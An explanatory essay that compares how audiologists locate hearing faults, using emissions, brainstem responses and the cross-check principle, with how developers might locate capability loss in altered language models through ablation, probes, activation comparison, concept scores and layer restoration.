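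Neither measurement could have located the fault alone. Emissions depend on the middle ear and the outer hair cells. The brainstem response depends on those same parts and also on the inner hair cells, their synapses and the nerve. If the emissions are normal and the brainstem response is not, the fault is probably in one of the parts that only the brainstem response needs:

| Emissions | Brainstem response | Where the fault probably is |
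|---|---|---|
| Present | Normal | No fault that these tests can detect |
| Absent | Present, but only for louder sounds | Middle ear or outer hair cells |
| Present | Absent or distorted | Inner hair cells, synapses, nerve or brainstem |
| Absent | Absent | Unclear |

Comparing air and bone thresholds relies on similar reasoning but can't distinguish hair cell damage from nerve damage. Otoacoustic emissions help because they return to the ear canal without involving the nerve.

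The last row of the table is a problem. *The audiological characteristics of infant auditory neuropathy patients without otoacoustic emission* reports that 20 to 80% of patients have emissions at their first visit, depending on the study, and that doctors can easily miss the diagnosis in the others. Of the 101 children with the condition in *An integrative approach for pediatric auditory neuropathy spectrum disorders* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2020), 61 had emissions at diagnosis, and 27 of those 61 later lost them.

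Testers can look instead for the cochlear microphonic, an electrical signal from the hair cells that follows the waveform of the sound. Turning a click upside down turns this signal upside down but leaves the nerve's response roughly the same. If n is the nerve's response and c is the microphonic, the two recordings are

R₁ = n + c  
R₂ = n − c  
so (R₁ − R₂) / 2 = c

The tester can therefore use the same electrodes to separate the hair cells' signal from the nerve's. Lin and colleagues found the microphonic in 95 of the 101 children. That figure is partly circular, since a child needed either emissions or a microphonic to be diagnosed, but it suggests that testers who check only emissions will miss many cases.

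Testing emissions alone can also make a deaf ear look healthy. *Unilateral Auditory Neuropathy Caused by Cochlear Nerve Deficiency* describes eight patients with profound hearing loss in one ear, whose MRI scans showed a deficient hearing nerve on that side. Newborns with this condition can pass a hearing screening that records only emissions.

Both measurements together still leave several possible sites for the damage. Lin and colleagues used medical histories, genetic tests and scans to narrow them down. They attributed 19 cases to the inner hair cells or synapses and 39 to the nerve or beyond, and thought that 17 might involve both. They could not place the other 26. Most of these attributions rest on what doctors already believe about each cause, such as premature birth, rather than on direct measurement of the site. The audiogram would not have helped, because neither average thresholds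 nor audiogram shapes differed significantly between groups with different causes.

The site of the damage matters when doctors consider a cochlear implant, which stimulates the nerve fibres electrically. De Siati, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2020), in *Auditory Neuropathy Spectrum Disorders*, explain that an implant bypasses faulty synapses but may not help much if the nerve is damaged. Of the 19 children in Lin's study who received implants, the 17 with normal-looking nerves did well. The two with deficient nerves still had the lowest possible score for intelligible speech after more than three years of rehabilitation. Two children are too few to establish a rule, and De Siati and colleagues cite good results in some patients whose damage lies beyond the synapse.

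The mismatch between tone and speech results is not a reliable sign of nerve damage either. Sagers and colleagues examined 30 donated ears that had lost many nerve cells but appeared to have kept their hair cells. For every additional 10% of nerve cells lost, tone thresholds were 6 dB worse on average, and word scores, available for half the ears, were 6.8 percentage points lower. Thresholds and word scores therefore got worse together, whereas Schuknecht's cats lost half the nerve with little change in their audiograms. Sagers and colleagues chose ears with severe nerve loss and had detailed hair cell counts for only ten, so undetected hair cell damage may explain part of the difference.

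### The cross-check principle

In 1976 James Jerger and Deborah Hayes published five children's cases to support their cross-check principle: an audiologist should not accept one test result until an independent test confirms it. One child was almost three and very hard to test. Behavioural tests had suggested a moderate conductive loss, but the child had a severe high-frequency loss in both ears, partly conductive and partly sensorineural.

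Audiologists still use the cross-check principle, but with different tests. Turner (2003), in *Double Checking the Cross-Check Principle*, calls the original protocol "essentially forgotten". *Auditory Steady-State Responses for Detecting Mild Hearing Loss*, a review of studies in children, found cross-checking in every study it selected, most often with brainstem responses and emissions.

A second test adds the most when its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose two tests each wrongly fail 10% of healthy cochleas. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of healthy cochleas will fail both. If both tests fail because of fluid in the middle ear, the figure stays close to 10%, and the second test adds almost nothing. Two benchmarks run on the same faulty server have the same weakness. A better cross-check would be to run one of them on different serving software, or to compare its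 result with a measurement from inside the model.

### Damaging models on purpose

To interpret a measurement from inside a model, a developer needs to know which parts support which abilities. Neurologists learned much of what they know about the brain by studying people who lost particular abilities after an injury. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses neurologists' categories of aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, to describe the effects of disrupting parts of a language model.

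The usual method is ablation. Researchers take some of a model's units, each of which carries one number in the calculation, and set their values to zero or replace them with values from a different input. They then test what the model can still do. Removing just a few units can greatly weaken an ability. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes 20 small Italian models with 1,300 units each. Removing three units lowered their accuracy on grammatical agreement between distant words to 52–56% in the difficult cases, which is close to chance.

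In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used a method from brain scanning to look for language units in much larger models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the two. When they switched these units off, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With the same number of random units switched off, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Switching off only the most selective 0.125% of units noticeably lowered scores on three language tests.

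The method worked much less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialized units for reasoning in only three of ten models, and for understanding other minds in four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 16 models. Removing the units most active during a task did no more harm than removing random ones. On a mathematics test, removing the least active units did the most harm. Removing "mathematics" units also damaged social reasoning more than removing "social" units did.

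One likely reason is that a unit can be very active without affecting the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected units by their estimated effect instead. They gave a model pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and calculated for each neuron

estimated effect = change in the neuron's activity between the problems × effect of a small change in its activity on the answer

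They did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each task, they disrupted the top 0.1% of neurons and measured the loss of accuracy on all the other tasks:

| Neurons disrupted | Loss on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Arithmetic, logic and code | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Reasoning about physical things | 16.0% | 4.1% |
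| Reasoning about people | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is the best evidence so far that different abilities depend on partly separate neurons. Some of the pattern might arise because tasks of the same kind share words and subjects as well as reasoning. However, GPT-2, an old model that represents word meanings but can't solve the reasoning problems, showed only the division between language and everything else. Han and colleagues also got similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their average value. It is still unclear how much of the contrast with Jamaa's results comes from how the teams selected units, since they also used different tasks and different kinds of unit.

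### What a double dissociation can prove

Removing part X of a model could ruin its arithmetic but hardly affect its grammar even if X isn't specialized for arithmetic. Arithmetic might be closer to the limit of what the model can do, where a general loss of ability lowers scores most.

Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms arithmetic more than grammar, while damage to another harms grammar more than arithmetic. General weakness alone can't easily produce both results, because it should harm the more demanding task more each time. Han's table contains many of these dissociations.

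However, a double dissociation can depend on how researchers choose which parts to remove. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, searched 17 models for neurons specific to Chinese and to English. When they ranked neurons by estimated effect, removing the Chinese ones harmed Chinese more than English in every model. Removing the English ones harmed English significantly more in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing the supposedly English neurons harmed Chinese more. The team also tried ranking neurons by activity in nine of the models, and each result held in seven.

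English may be hard to isolate because so much else in these models depends on it. *LangFIR* (2026) reports that removing two internal features tied to a language in Llama-3.1 8B harmed almost only that language. English was the exception, since removing its features did almost nothing. The paper suggests that English is entangled with the model's general concepts. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found that removing such features mainly harmed the matching language. So there is some specialization by language, but a developer shouldn't expect to find neatly separate English and Chinese parts.

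Selectivity also fades as the damage grows. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 0.5% of units most involved in grammar lowered the score on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. When 5% of units were removed, the drops were 15.17% for the grammar units and 12.72% for random ones. This suggests quantization would be hard to diagnose from its symptoms, because rounding changes nearly every weight a little instead of removing a small, well-chosen set.

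In these experiments, the researchers knew what they had removed and observed which tasks failed. A developer with a damaged model starts from the failures and has to work out which part caused them. Many kinds of damage could produce the same failures, and self-repair can hide the effect of a missing part altogether.

### Lesions in a chip with a known design

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this kind of reasoning on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that was used in early home computers and game consoles. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip. They then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

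Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations such as adding numbers, and a game fails if it relies on an operation that the damage has broken. A neuroscientist could therefore find a perfect double dissociation, with one transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs, even though neither transistor is specific to a game.

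The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. If removing certain neurons ruins its chemistry answers, those neurons might store chemistry knowledge, or they might handle subscripts, long words or some step that chemistry questions use more often. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. Han's closely matched pairs of problems come closer to testing a single operation, though a language model performs many operations even to add two numbers.

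Jonas and Kording set a high standard because they wanted to know how the chip computes, which a repairer doesn't need to know. If a console no longer starts Donkey Kong and replacing one transistor fixes it, the repairer has located the fault, even without knowing what that transistor does. But many transistors might cause the same failure, so the repairer couldn't have identified the faulty one from the list of games that fail.

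### Can a probe find what the model can't use?

Researchers can also look for information inside a model without damaging anything. They use a probe, a small program trained to read a fact from the model's activations, which are the numbers its units produce while it processes text. Wu and colleagues gave 17 models the names of 45 cities and trained probes to read off latitude and longitude. In every model, the probes accounted for 43 to 68% of the variation in location among cities left out of the probes' training. When the researchers shuffled the locations, the figure fell to about zero, so the probes were not just finding patterns in noise.

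A probe might let a developer reason as audiologists do about auditory neuropathy. Suppose an altered model can no longer identify which of two cities is further north. If a probe can recover latitude from the altered model's middle layers as accurately as from the reference copy's, the information has probably reached those layers, and the fault is more likely to be later in the calculation. If the probe fails, the information may be missing, or the model may have stored it in a form that this probe can't read.

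A probe can read information that the model never uses. Wu and colleagues found single neurons that responded strongly to a concept such as Paris. Forcing one of these neurons to stay active degraded the model's text instead of making it write about Paris, but adding a pattern spread across many neurons shifted a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower. A normal probe result is therefore weaker evidence than a normal otoacoustic emission, which comes from the same cells that amplify sound for hearing. A probe also cannot reveal the loss of anything it was not trained to read.

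### Comparing two copies layer by layer

A developer who has both copies can give them the same text and compare their activations at every layer. If h is the list of activations at some layer of the reference copy and h′ is the matching list in the altered copy, a simple measure of the difference is

d = |h′ − h| / |h|

where the bars mean the overall size of a list. Dividing by |h| matters because activations are much larger in some layers and models than in others. Wu and colleagues found that adding what looked like a standard change, without this adjustment, disturbed between 12 and 27% of the signal depending on the model. The uneven disturbance helped create a false impression that larger models were easier to steer.

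Suppose the difference d is 1 to 3% in the first ten layers, 20% in the eleventh, and 20 to 25% in the layers after it. The eleventh layer is the most likely source of the damage. The later layers differ partly because they receive its altered output, so the layer with the largest difference may not be where the damage began.

However, the size of a difference may not reflect how harmful it is. Like the log-probability tracking that customers can do from outside, the measure detects a change without showing whether the model has lost capability. Activations from layers with very different sizes may also respond differently to equal percentage changes.

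Studies of models with known damage give some idea of what activations can reveal. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) tests how well activations from intact and damaged models predict recordings from people's brains. Removing about 1% of the weights, chosen because all the languages relied on them, sharply worsened the predictions. Removing weights that mattered to one language had smaller and more selective effects. Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B at 16 and 8 bits. The neurons that tracked the size of numbers responded identically, and the effect of adding concept patterns was 4.9 in one copy and 4.3 in the other, a difference within the margin of error. This suggests that those features survive at 8 bits, but the team did not look for lost abilities.

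### Losses concept by concept

Bohacek and colleagues found concepts missing from benchmarks by splitting a model's activity into labelled concepts with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. They used the same tool to find concepts that a model handles badly. For each concept they calculated

score = Σ(m × s) / Σs

where m is the mark for one question, s is how strongly the concept was active in it, and Σ means adding up over all the questions. Questions in which the concept is strongly active count most.

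For Llama-3.1 8B, high-scoring concepts included programming and promising to help, while low-scoring ones included politely refusing a request, dates and durations, and palindromes. Earlier research had found that models struggle with several of these low-scoring concepts, which is some support for the method. The model's scores were also stable, with a standard deviation of only 0.014 across 100 repeats of the analysis, each leaving out a random fifth of the questions. A tool trained on a different model, Gemma 2 2B, identified similar themes but not the same individual concepts.

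Stability doesn't show that the scores measure what their labels suggest. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may score badly only because it tends to come up in hard questions. Comparing two copies on the same questions should remove much of this problem. The team's five models did not include a compressed copy of another, so the following adaptation is untested. The numbers are invented:

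| Question | Activity of "dates" in the reference copy | Reference copy's mark | Altered copy's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The reference copy's score for dates is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 2.0, or 0.80. The altered copy's score is (0.6 + 0.1) / 2.0, or 0.35. The loss of 0.45 is larger than the 25-point fall in the plain score because the question that only the altered copy missed was the one most concerned with dates.

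Both calculations need to use the reference copy's activity, because the method misses any concept that the model supplying the activity doesn't represent. If the damage had erased the "dates" pattern in question A, the altered copy's own activity there would be zero, and using it would drop the question from the sum. The altered copy's score would then be 0.7 / 1.1, or 0.64, which would hide most of the loss.

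Some concepts would also be flagged by chance. The Llama tool has more than 45,000 concepts, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 450 of them in an undamaged copy. A developer would have to treat the flagged concepts as suggestions, write new questions about the most important ones, and give the questions to both copies.

### Putting the old parts back

Unlike an audiologist, a developer can replace parts of the altered model with parts from the reference copy. Quantization and most fine-tuning leave a model's layout unchanged, so the developer can copy over a single layer, test the result, undo the change and try the next layer. Suppose the reference scores 80% and the altered copy 60%. If restoring layer 12 raises the score to 76% and no other layer raises it above 61%, most of the damage is in layer 12. If there are 30 layers and restoring each one raises the score by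 less than a point, the damage is probably spread across many layers.

Restoring a model's original layers one at a time can still give misleading results. If layers 12 and 20 are both damaged and the model needs both, restoring only one may not bring the capability back. Restoring a fine-tuned layer may also remove the improvement the developer wanted. The developer can put back whatever pruning removed, but can't swap old layers into a model trained from scratch, because its layers don't correspond to the old model's.

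Damage is much easier to locate in the ear than in a language model, because virtually every human cochlea has the same map from pitch to place. Nobody has a comparable map for language models. Han and colleagues found a similar overall pattern of shared neurons in all six of their models (an average correlation of 0.70), so a rough map of broad abilities may be possible, but it couldn't be used to find the specific neurons in a new model. Details also vary between model families. Wu and colleagues found that neurons tuned to a particular middle-sized number were common among the best number neurons in Llama models but rare in Qwen models.

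Audiologists need a map of the auditory system partly because they can't replace a synapse to see whether hearing improves. If restoring one layer of a model recovers most of a lost capability, a developer can store that layer at higher precision without knowing what the layer does.
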